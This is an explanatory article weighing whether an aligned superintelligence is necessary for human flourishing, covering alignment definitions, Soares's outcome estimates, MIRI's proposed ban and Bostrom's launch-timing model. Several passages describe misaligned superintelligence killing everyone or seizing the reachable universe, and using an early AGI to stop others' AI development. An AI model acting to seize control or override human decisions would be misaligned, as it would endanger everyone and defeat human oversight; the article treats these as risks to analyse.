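# Is an aligned superintelligence necessary for human flourishing?

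## What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean in this question

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Much of the debate about it concerns danger, because a number of researchers think a superintelligence with the wrong aims could kill everyone. Some of them also think humanity should eventually build one, because a civilisation that never did would lose most of what its future could have been worth. Others agree that a superintelligence with the right aims would secure a good future but think people could also get there without one, more slowly. Whether these two views contradict each other depends on what their holders mean by "a good future", "without" and "necessary", and writers on the subject use all three loosely.

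### Superintelligence, and how the question arose

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2006 described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from original scientific work to wisdom and dealing with other people. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes this passage as the canonical description. Under Bostrom's definition, the intellect could be a single computer, a network of machines or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. In the debate about AI, the word usually covers only machines, so a person with a greatly enhanced brain counts as an alternative to superintelligence, not a case of it.

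Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Microsoft's AI chief, Suleyman (2025), draws the line in about the same place in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, where AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond it. But Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, chooses not to define either term precisely because he says his argument does not depend on the difference, and several other writers say "AGI" where they plainly mean superintelligence.

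The idea that humanity might need such a machine goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". In a better-known passage, which Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes at length, Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at all such activities would design better machines than humans can. Human intelligence would soon be far behind. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

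Someone could accept either of those claims and reject the other. According to the opening sentence, superintelligence is necessary for survival. The remark about the last invention implies that a controllable superintelligence is sufficient, at least for all later inventing.

Bostrom later gave a reason to worry about never building superintelligence. He defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, and his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* lists permanent stagnation as one kind. Humanity might survive for a very long time and still never reach technological maturity, which he defines as productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. On this classification, even a stable world without war or collapse can be an existential catastrophe. A permanent ban on superintelligence would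 cause that catastrophe if technological maturity requires superintelligence, but the classification alone does not show that it does.

### Two meanings of "aligned"

Good's condition about docility is an early version of what researchers now call alignment, a term with a narrow and a broad sense.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the narrow sense in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which defines an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He called this "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He compares the AI to a human assistant who is doing their best but might buy apples, believing that their employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. Christiano would still call the assistant aligned, because his definition concerns motive, not knowledge or skill. It also doesn't require the employer's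 wishes to be good. He kept the definition narrow because he thought that many of the problems a broader one would include were much less urgent and would probably need quite different techniques.

Full alignment is a stricter standard. It means that a superintelligence's makers have successfully aimed it at what humanity would want on full reflection. The best-known attempt to spell this out is "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that the AI would do what people now living would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and understood themselves perfectly. It would act on those wishes only to the extent that they agreed. For example, it would protect people from death because nearly everyone would still want not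 to die, but it would not act on preferences about pizza toppings, since people might never agree on them. Yudkowsky does not recommend this goal for the first advanced AI because he thinks it is far too complicated. He suggests it for a later machine, after a more limited one has removed the immediate danger.

One of Arbital's examples shows how the two senses differ. A man wants the law to forbid green shoes and sincerely believes that his motives are good. If he could see all his own emotions, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. Now suppose he operates a superintelligence. If it is intent-aligned with him, it will try to get him the ban, but if it is fully aligned, it won't, because he would not want the ban on reflection and presumably neither would anybody else. In neither case has the machine malfunctioned. The same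 difference would arise if he wanted a law against a religion or an ethnic group.

### Required, enough, or merely helpful

Swartz (1997) gives the standard definitions in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*. A is necessary for B if B cannot occur without A, and sufficient for B if A guarantees B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as examples of necessary conditions for human life. They are not sufficient, since people who have enough of both can still die of other causes.

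Swartz illustrates a condition that is sufficient but not necessary with a trip from Calgary to Vancouver. An uneventful flight will get a traveller there, but so will a train, a car, a bicycle, a horse or a long walk. The flight must be uneventful because one that crashes won't reach Vancouver, and the superintelligence must similarly be "aligned" because a misaligned one might not lead to human flourishing.

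The flight can also be called an enabler, meaning that it makes the result more likely, quicker or better without being required for it. People blur this difference in everyday speech, as when a traveller says "I need to fly" and means only that the drive is long. Much of what people write about the benefits of superintelligence, such as faster cures and cheaper energy, shows at most that it would be an enabler, unless they also give a reason to think that nothing slower would ever achieve the same results.

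Any two conditions stand in exactly one of four relations. The everyday cases below are Swartz's.

| Aligned superintelligence is... | Everyday case | What follows for a good future |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | Being a male parent, for being a father | There is no good future without it, and with it a good future is certain |
| Necessary, not sufficient | Having a ticket, for winning the lottery | There is no good future without it, but things can still go wrong with it |
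| Sufficient, not necessary | Taking an uneventful flight, for reaching Vancouver | It would secure a good future, and so might something else |
| Neither | Being the cleverest student, for getting the top grade | Good futures are possible without it and bad ones with it, though it may still improve the odds |

Claims of sufficiency and claims of necessity tend to fail in different ways, and an example from Swartz covers both. A textbook author listed five conditions for hearing music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player, including good batteries, plugged-in earphones and a tape with music on it, and declared that together they were sufficient. Swartz's students kept finding conditions the author had missed: the listener must not be deaf, the tape must not be at its end, and the listener must not die between pressing the button and hearing the first note. A single overlooked condition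 makes a claim of sufficiency false, and there may be no practical limit to the number of conditions that could be overlooked.

The batteries seem necessary but aren't, because a Walkman can also run from a mains adapter. It needs a power source, and batteries are only one option. Likewise, someone who says that a good future requires superintelligence must show both that a good future needs whatever superintelligence would supply and that nothing else could supply it.

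"Necessary" here means that humans, with the abilities they have and in the universe they live in, could not in practice reach a good future without an aligned superintelligence. Nobody thinks superintelligence is part of the definition of a good future, the way having four sides is part of the definition of a square.

### Three bars for a good future

Whether superintelligence is necessary for human flourishing depends on what "flourishing" means, which can be something modest or something enormous. Similarly, a traveller who could otherwise drive to Vancouver has to fly if the meeting starts in three hours.

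The lowest bar is *ordinary flourishing*, in which most people live healthy, free and meaningful lives of a kind that people today would recognise. Some people already live such lives, but most of the world would have to catch up.

The middle bar is a *common-sense utopia*, a lasting, rich and free society in which everyone lives very well. In a typical version, a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose. All of them are very happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war. Science still advances without endangering the world, and there is very little suffering among animals or any minds that run on computers.

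The highest bar is a *near-best future*, one that realises almost all the value it could have had. One way to measure that value is to compare gambles. If human extinction within a few hundred years counts as zero, a future has a fraction *p* of the best possible future's value when it is worth the same as a gamble with a probability *p* of the best possible future and extinction otherwise. For example, suppose people could choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Those who prefer the gamble think the utopia has less than a tenth of the best future's value, so for them the middle bar is far below the top one. Near-best futures may also be very hard to reach, with or without superintelligence. Finer scales exist, including one with seven classes of outcome, but three bars are enough to separate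 most of the disagreements.

Whether superintelligence is necessary depends on how high the bar for flourishing is set, so two people can give opposite answers about the same world and both be right. Suppose that over the next two centuries ordinary medicine, clean energy and decent government spread until nearly everyone on Earth lives a long and free life, and nobody ever builds a superintelligence. In that world superintelligence was not necessary for ordinary flourishing, because people flourish without it. But suppose also that most of the value the future could hold lies in settling distant galaxies, or in kinds of mind far richer than the human one, and that unaided humans could never achieve either. Then the same world has missed most of that value, and superintelligence was necessary for a near-best future.

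If each bar means "at least this good", anything necessary for a lower bar is also necessary for every higher one. For example, if people cannot reach even ordinary flourishing without superintelligence, they cannot reach anything better without it. Anything sufficient for a higher bar is also sufficient for every lower one, so if an aligned superintelligence guarantees a near-best future, it also guarantees ordinary flourishing. Neither inference works in reverse. Superintelligence could be necessary for the best future imaginable even if people can live well without it, and it could make everyone comfortable without leading to the best future.

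### Never, later, and for whom

Forgoing superintelligence means never building it, while delaying it means building it later. People confuse the two in public debate, partly because a ban looks much the same in its first year whether it is meant to be permanent or temporary. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, for example, call for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the treaty they propose has no end date. Yet Bostrom observes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long delay.

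The same distinction applies to "necessary". If superintelligence is necessary *ever*, a civilisation that never builds it will fall short of the chosen bar, but it could still wait three hundred years. The claim that it is necessary *soon* means that waiting would itself lose us the good future, which takes a further argument, for instance that some other disaster will arrive first. Good's opening sentence makes this stronger claim by specifying "early construction". *What is it to solve the alignment problem* points out that a society that avoids the problem by not building superintelligent agents must either keep anyone from ever building them or face the problem later, and then handle it or fail.

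How bad a delay is depends on whose interests count. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which considers people who already exist, from an impersonal one, which also considers future generations who may or may not exist depending on what we do now. Individual deaths matter a great deal from the person-affecting perspective. Existential risk becomes the central concern from the impersonal perspective, because extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived afterwards from existing.

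On the impersonal view, a two-hundred-year delay that makes superintelligence much safer may well be worthwhile, since the future could last for millions of years. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can in theory be the best choice on that view if they lower existential risk. The delay looks different on the person-affecting view, because everyone alive today will die before it ends unless medicine finds another way to extend life greatly. For them, it is no different from never building superintelligence at all.

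## The view that the best possible futures need superintelligence

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and whose staff warn that superintelligence will probably kill everyone. In his 2022 essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Soares argued that humanity should still build a superintelligence eventually, with great care. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, assembled the essay from a shorter draft and conversations with Soares, and contributed many of its categories.

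Soares wrote it partly because he worried that people who heard his warnings would think he opposed the technology. He describes himself as "pro-singularity" and as a transhumanist, meaning someone who wants people to move beyond the limits of their current bodies and brains.

Soares uses "far from sufficient" in the title to mean that building a superintelligence is not enough if it has the wrong aims. He expects that one built with anything like current methods would kill everyone and turn the reachable universe into a "valueless wasteland". In this essay he treats full alignment as enough for an amazing future, though other writers say that even a fully aligned superintelligence would leave us short of one.

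### Why human minds might fall short

Soares calls intelligence "our world's universal problem-solver". He says that with more of it, people can find some solutions faster and find others they would otherwise never find. The second claim matters most here, because a machine that only sped things up would help but wouldn't be necessary, since humans could get the same results by waiting.

He thinks some solutions are permanently out of reach for humans because people can hold fewer than ten things in working memory at once. A superintelligence might attend to millions of complex thoughts and all the relationships between them at the same time. If solving a problem requires seeing a million parts at once, a committee of humans may not be able to solve it by dividing it up.

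Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gives a more historical version of the argument in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a podcast interview. He says that almost all the greatest improvements in human welfare came from people applying their intelligence to new technologies and problems. A machine radically smarter than us could therefore bring abundance and flourishing on a scale that he thinks would not be possible otherwise. The history shows that intelligence is very useful, but it doesn't show that humans will eventually get stuck, because in every example human intelligence worked well enough. To show that, Bourgon needs something like Soares's point about working memory, and nobody knows how many important problems that point applies to.

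Soares also thinks that deciding what the future should look like is one of the hard problems. He expects the best possible future to look "unrecognizably alien" and to include new kinds of minds that realise our ideals better than we do. Someone has to work out which minds to create, and he thinks humanity would do this better with reliable superhuman help. A superintelligence might set up some guardrails and then hand many of the decisions back to people.

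He is less sure that the new minds should be enormous. In a footnote, he says that a mind the size of a star might be good for little beyond proving a few more theorems, and that the same matter might be better used for civilisations of people with smaller brains. If so, a superintelligence would matter mainly for finding and building the best future, and the people living in it might not be so different from us.

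Soares therefore concludes that giving up on superintelligence altogether would probably make the future "orders of magnitude worse" than one with a fully aligned superintelligence. He calls this his default guess.

### The seven outcomes

Bensinger asked Soares to sort possible futures into seven classes. Most of the classes refer to our "universe-shard", Soares's term for the part of the universe that humanity could reach before cosmic expansion or the borders of an advanced alien civilisation stopped it.

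| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future realises at least 95% of its potential value |
| Weak Utopia | It loses more than 5%, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations, where lives are fuller and safer than ours |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
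| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but not as bad as the last class |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Soares's Strong Utopia is roughly what the last section called a near-best future. His other classes don't match the lower bars, because he measures outcomes on the scale of galaxies. Suppose ten billion people live wonderful lives on Earth for a million years and nobody ever settles another star. That future meets the bar for ordinary flourishing and perhaps for a common-sense utopia. But it falls far short of filling the reachable universe with fairly happy people, so by his definitions it would be some kind of "Meh". His classes are therefore little help in deciding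 whether humans could flourish in this way without superintelligence.

Soares then estimates how likely each outcome is in four scenarios. He says the numbers are rough, that he made them up without a model, and that he might change them after a few more minutes of thought. He gives them because he thinks they are more informative than words like "unlikely".

In the best scenario, humans solve every problem in aiming a superintelligence at what we would ideally want. Soares puts the chance of utopia in that case at 100%, to the nearest percentage point. One reader complained that this was true by definition, since the question already assumes a machine that creates good outcomes. A respondent conceded most of the point but defended the question as a baseline for the other three. I. J. Good's docile machine would not necessarily fit this scenario, since it might obey people with foolish or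 cruel wishes.

At the other extreme, humans build a misaligned superintelligence. Soares expects it to fill the universe with something like tiny molecular squiggles, which is his example of Unconscious Meh. He thinks such a machine would very probably not be conscious, so nobody would be there to enjoy the result.

In a third scenario, a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem arrives tomorrow and takes over. Soares thinks this would usually be much better than a takeover by a misaligned machine, because evolution shaped the aliens too, so they are more likely to care about something we would recognise. He imagines a species of ant-people who would happily lay eggs in human corpses, but whose civilisation might still be worth having in the universe. He expects such a future to be much worse than one run by humans, however.

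In the remaining scenario, the one that bears on whether superintelligence is necessary, humans "limp along" without ever developing advanced AI or radically more intelligent brains. Soares finds this so implausible that he imagines we are living in a simulation whose operator keeps stopping us. If it happened in real life, he would suspect that a permanent dictatorship hostile to new technology had taken over.

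### Why aliens dominate the numbers

Soares thinks humans without superintelligence would do badly, mainly because somebody else would eventually conquer them. He puts the odds at four to one. His argument starts from when humans appeared in the history of the universe.

If intelligent life hardly ever evolves, nobody is around to interfere, and a species like ours could appear at any time when the chemistry allows. But if it evolves easily, many species will want more resources, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. They will spread out at a large fraction of the speed of light and take whatever they find, so late in the universe's history no unclaimed planets will be left for a new species to evolve on. Any species that finds itself on an unclaimed planet should therefore expect to be early.

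Humans seem to have appeared early. Soares guesses that we arrived within about a billion years of when intelligent life first became feasible, with ten billion years as a weak upper limit. We could probably have evolved at least 100 million years sooner if the age of dinosaurs had been shorter. He considers our early arrival weak to moderate evidence that intelligent life evolves easily and that we will one day meet other intelligent life.

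By the same reasoning, Soares expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away. If they had started 100 million years before us and lived closer than that, they could have reached Earth already, and would not have left it alone for us to evolve on. He estimates that what humans do with AI will determine what happens to the stars within about 250 million light-years of us.

The outcome at the border depends on who has the better technology, and humans who had never built a superintelligence would be the weaker side. If humans arrive with an aligned superintelligence, Soares expects both sides to have reached the limits of what physics allows, so neither could easily destroy the other and they would trade. He guesses that many aliens would trade grudgingly and would kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller number would be friendly.

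This argument rests on several uncertain steps. Soares's estimate of how late we are ranges from 100 million to ten billion years, and humans are the only technological species anybody has observed. He credits much of his thinking to the economist Robin Hanson, who has written about expansionist aliens, but says he hasn't read Hanson's main paper on them. He also supposes that a third of advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with their own AI, but says he has little argument for that number.

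Soares's guesses together imply a probability of 0.2 that humans keep control of their part of the universe. The remaining 0.8 splits roughly two to one between aliens who still control their civilisation and misaligned machines that have replaced the aliens who built them. He rounds these two weights to 0.5 and 0.3.

### Working through the odds

If humans keep control, Soares's odds for the first six outcomes, from Strong Utopia down to Weak Dystopia, are 10:50:2:5:5:1, with Strong Dystopia at about zero. The odds sum to 73, so the chance of a Strong Utopia is 10/73, or about 14%. Since humans have a one-in-five chance of keeping control, this adds about 3 percentage points to the overall chance of a Strong Utopia. The same calculation for every outcome and every possible winner gives overall odds of roughly 1:5:7:5:14:1, which Bensinger rounded to whole numbers.

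The table shows where each part of the total comes from, in percentage points. It counts the misaligned machines' whole share as Unconscious Meh, in line with what Soares expects of them. The aliens' column is the remainder of his total, so it is approximate.

| Outcome | Odds if humans keep control | Humans keep control (0.2) | Aliens take over (0.5) | Alien-built AI takes over (0.3) | Overall chance |
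|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 10 | 3 | under 1 | 0 | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | 50 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 15% |
| Pretty Good | 2 | under 1 | 21 | 0 | 21% |
| Conscious Meh | 5 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 15% |
| Unconscious Meh | 5 | 1 | 11 | 30 | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | 1 | under 1 | 3 | 0 | 3% |

Within the alien scenario, Soares's total implies about a 40% chance that the aliens make something Pretty Good, about a 50% chance of one kind of Meh or the other, and only a few per cent for either kind of utopia. These odds are double the figures in the aliens' column. Nearly all the probability of utopia in the overall total comes from the fifth of cases in which humans keep control.

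So the chance that unaided humans reach a Strong Utopia is roughly 14% multiplied by the chance that nobody conquers them. That comes to about 8% if the danger from aliens is 40%, half of Soares's 80% estimate, and 14% if there are no such aliens.

### Is it really necessary?

Taken strictly, the title is false by Soares's own estimates. He gives humanity a 14% chance of a Strong Utopia, and an 82% chance of a Weak Utopia or better, if it never builds a superintelligence and nobody conquers it. He says many people around him think that humans left to themselves tend to create dystopias or kill themselves, but he thinks "we'd probably do fine".

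Soares expects such humans to do what the superintelligence would have done, "but the long way". It would take an absurdly large number of them, working together very slowly and in just the right way. They would also need the freedom to leave, so that when an old society collapsed under its own bureaucracy, a group could settle elsewhere and try another way of living. Eventually, some of these groups would get it right. Without that freedom, Soares sees a big chance that humanity would fall into a bad state and stay there. He takes some comfort in thinking that societies that crush open debate also tend to be bad at science, and so are less likely to spread to the stars.

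He must therefore mean something weaker by "necessary", namely that without superintelligence we should expect to lose most of the value we could have had. Even this claim depends on the aliens more than the essay makes obvious. A Strong Utopia realises at least 95% of the potential value, so a 14% chance of one is by itself worth about 13% of the best possible future. If nobody conquers us, a fully aligned superintelligence could therefore make the future at most about eight times better on average (unless the rare dystopias are extraordinarily bad). Going without it would be a huge loss, but one of less than an order of magnitude. If we include the aliens, the chance of a Strong Utopia falls to 3%, and the superintelligence could make the future up to about thirty-five times better. Soares's phrase "orders of magnitude" fits the second figure much better than the first.

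The *typical* future without superintelligence could still be orders of magnitude worse than the best one. The most likely result when humans are left alone is a Weak Utopia, and Soares never says whether that has 90% of the potential value or a thousandth of it. In the comments, a reader pointed out that there is a lot of room between losing 5% of the future's value and losing 95%. Bensinger leaned towards the extremes, replying that securing even 1% is like getting the first 999 digits of a 1,000-digit combination lock right, so anyone who managed it would probably go on to secure much more. If he is right, a Weak Utopia probably has either nearly all of the potential value or almost none of it, and superintelligence is far more important in the second case.

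The imaginary operator of Soares's simulation forbids radical intelligence amplification as well as advanced AI, although Soares says the result depends a lot on exactly how much of either the operator allows. Bensinger thinks the scenario allows mind uploading (copying a person's mind onto a computer and running it there), because the 82% seems unlikely to him if humans can't upload themselves at all. He admits he may have misunderstood Soares.

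If Bensinger is right, the world "without superintelligence" could contain vast numbers of digital people who think much faster than we do, provided that none of them reasons better. Many people would say that thinking machines had transformed such a world. We can learn little from the 82% about a world in which people stop developing computers and carry on as they are.

### What readers objected to

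One commenter thought Soares had concluded too quickly that if aliens exist, they would defeat humans. The commenter understood Hanson to estimate that we will meet aliens in about 500 million years, and pointed out that humans have achieved a great deal in the last two hundred years. If each generation were a little more intelligent than the last, the commenter argued, people would surely reach the limits of technology within a million years and have hundreds of millions of years left to prepare.

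Bensinger answered that they would reach a limit, and much sooner than that, especially with fast-running uploads, but it would be the limit of the technology that human minds can understand and build. He thinks a mind as large as Jupiter could go much further, because it could picture the connections between millions of machines at once. Even in a space battle with equal numbers of fighters, he expects that a superintelligence controlling all its fighters in real time would easily defeat humans flying theirs by hand.

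This answers the objection only if human understanding has an important limit. The commenter's slow improvement from one generation to the next could get past that limit, and the scenario excludes it only if thousands of small gains count as radical amplification, which they arguably do. But then the scenario forbids a change that might happen anyway over a million years, and the humans who lose to the aliens are ones whom somebody has prevented from changing.

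An alien invasion 500 million years from now would not stop people from living well for the next thousand years, or the next million. Competition with aliens is therefore a reason for people who value distant galaxies to think superintelligence is necessary in the very long run, but not a reason to think ordinary flourishing requires it.

The same commenter asked why Soares guesses that many aliens are smarter or better coordinated than humans, and said that learning of his intuition was no reason to adopt it. Bensinger did not know Soares's reasoning, but saw the essay as a way to share background assumptions that rarely come up in discussions of AI, so that people could find out where they disagree. The numbers seem useful for that purpose. They show that Soares's view depends heavily on aliens and on how much better the best future is than a merely human one, but they give an outsider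 little reason to share his estimate of either.

Bensinger agreed with the commenter that pausing AI for 500 years would forfeit only a tiny part of the resources humanity could reach, and would be well worth it if the dangers were real. He replied that the essay is about forgoing superintelligence, not delaying it. Soares's sphere has a radius of 250 million light-years, so even if the pause reduced that radius by a full 500 light-years, the sphere would lose only about six millionths of its volume.

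### Never building it, and banning it now

Bensinger put MIRI's position more strongly than Soares did. He wrote on Twitter that MIRI's leadership thinks never building AGI (by which he evidently also means superintelligence) would be "the worst catastrophe in history". They think it would mean losing almost all the value the future could have, and that humanity should not accept it.

*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* makes a similar argument without any aliens. It urges people who give great weight to future generations to treat a failure to develop transformative AI as a core concern. It argues that if such AI is plausibly necessary for certain very valuable futures, preventing it could forfeit enormous value. Soares tries to establish that condition in his essay.

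Three years after that essay, Soares and Yudkowsky called for an open-ended ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025), a podcast interview about the book, Soares argued for an international ban on research towards superintelligence. He and his colleagues had changed their view of how to survive superintelligence, but he had not changed his mind about the technology itself.

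In 2022 Soares saw no plausible way for humanity to avoid building superintelligence forever. He thought the most promising way to stop dangerous AI from spreading was to use one of the first AGIs to prevent others from building more. People would need to align that AGI well enough for this one job, and could then take as long as they liked to solve the harder problem of aligning a machine with open-ended goals. By January 2024, when Bourgon set out a new strategy for MIRI, its staff had lost hope that anyone would find the technical solutions in time. They had gained some hope about politics, because the public and policymakers had reacted to ChatGPT and to warnings about extinction more sensibly than the staff had expected.

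In the same document, Bourgon wanted governments to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity's understanding had "drastically changed" and people could keep such systems away from malicious or careless users. A footnote cites Soares's essay and says that MIRI would consider it an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. In its communications strategy that May, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

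Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same on the website that accompanies their book. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that he and Soares would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. He spent several years trying to hurry the technology along before he realised that a more intelligent machine would not automatically be a good one. He calls "now or never" a false choice, because people could also take the time to do the job properly. He compares building superintelligence now to jumping off a cliff because the altitude makes you uncomfortable, when there are other ways down the mountain.

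Some critics think the book hides this. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes the book's statement that humanity "could still decide not to build it", and says that a reader who takes this at face value would conclude that nobody should ever build it. The article contrasts this with a footnote in a 2024 MIRI report saying that people should build such systems "once we know how to do so safely". The complaint about the book's sentence is reasonable, although the book's website states the authors' view plainly. Truthdig also claims that they want superintelligence as soon as possible, which is misleading unless "possible" includes "safe", because they would rather wait a very long time than take the risk.

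Their estimates of the danger explain why they can want superintelligence so much and still want to stop people from building it. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90% if governments don't step in soon and aggressively. At best, carrying on as we are therefore has less than a 10% chance of leading to a Strong Utopia. Never building superintelligence has about a 3% chance on Soares's numbers, with aliens included. Someone who cared only about the very best futures might therefore prefer building it now to never building it. But Soares thinks utopia is almost certain if people wait until they can fully align a superintelligence, and waiting would lose almost nothing on a cosmic scale. If all these estimates are right, a long ban that eventually ends is far better than either alternative.

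The ban does have to end, though, and ending it would be difficult. Yudkowsky and Soares want it to cover research as well as large computers. As they explain in *Why a research ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, a single paper in 2017 started the boom in large language models, and a few more discoveries like it might let people train dangerous AI on ordinary consumer hardware. They would make it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms, which they think would deter perhaps 99.9% of people. The police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest, as they would with anyone who enriched uranium in a garage.

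Governments that had imposed the ban would need to know when to lift it, and Bourgon concedes in a footnote that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to proceed. Partly for that reason, Bourgon mentions Soares's proposal that researchers work on enhancing human minds in the meantime, since progress would be easier to judge and the risks much lower. If regulators never felt sure enough to lift the ban, humanity would end up with the permanent halt that MIRI's leadership calls unacceptable.

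## The view that people alive today need superintelligence

A century-long ban would be a negligible loss on the cosmic scale that Soares uses, but nearly everyone now alive would die before it ended. Bostrom weighs those deaths in his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that without it everyone now alive will die within a few decades anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from old age and illness.

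He thinks it is a mistake to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe, while humanity is in danger even if it doesn't build superintelligence. He instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation might kill them, but if it works they will have many more years in better health. Whether to go ahead, and when, depends on how dangerous the operation is, how good life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available.

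Bostrom's paper takes the person-affecting view, so it counts only people who already exist. He planned a matching analysis from the impersonal view but left it for future work, which he admits may never happen. He also leaves out aliens, simulations and digital minds, so his argument has almost nothing in common with Soares's. Someone who doesn't care about distant galaxies could still want superintelligence to avoid dying.

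### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it, the average person has 40 years left, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, rejuvenation medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and that this rate will never rise. About 0.07% of such people die each year, so the average person would live roughly another 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

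Suppose the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. People can then expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, which is better than 40 if:

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Launching therefore raises life expectancy unless it is almost certain to kill everyone. Even with a 90% chance of extinction, the average is 140 years, more than three times the current 40. But if superintelligence never cures ageing and adds only 20 years, the average after a success is 60 years, and launching raises life expectancy only if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

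The general condition also allows for how good those years are:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. At a constant death rate *m*, people live for another 1/*m* years on average, so *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the limit rises from 97% to 98.6%. In the 60-year case, it rises from 33% to 67%, or to 93% if life is ten times as good.

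The risk in these formulas is the risk of death. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the highest tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than that of death.

A reader complained that the figure of 1,400 years looked arbitrary, and Bostrom more or less agreed. He had chosen it to show that life expectancy rises even when the risk from AI is quite high, because he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply the opposite. The exact number hardly matters for that purpose, since any enormously long life gives a limit close to 100%. But it does matter that superintelligence cures ageing, as the 60-year case shows.

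### How long to wait

People can also launch later, when safety research has made superintelligence less dangerous. But some of them will die while they wait. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed fraction *g* each year, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). If people launch after *t* years, their expected remaining life is:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

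The first part is the time people can expect to live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

For example, suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year removes about two percentage points of risk. But one person in forty dies during that year, and four-fifths of them would have lived for centuries if the launch had gone ahead. That loss is also about two percentage points, so it nearly cancels the gain. The best time to launch is about eight months away, when the risk has fallen to just under 19%.

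The table gives the best delay for several other cases. The second column, calculated from the formula, shows the risk at which people should stop waiting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Starting at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
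| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, but a commenter noticed that this doesn't match his formula.)

An early launch makes sense if safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If it is very fast, the risk soon becomes tiny and there is little reason to wait longer. If it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that people might as well accept it while they are still alive to benefit. Long delays make sense when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but not negligible.

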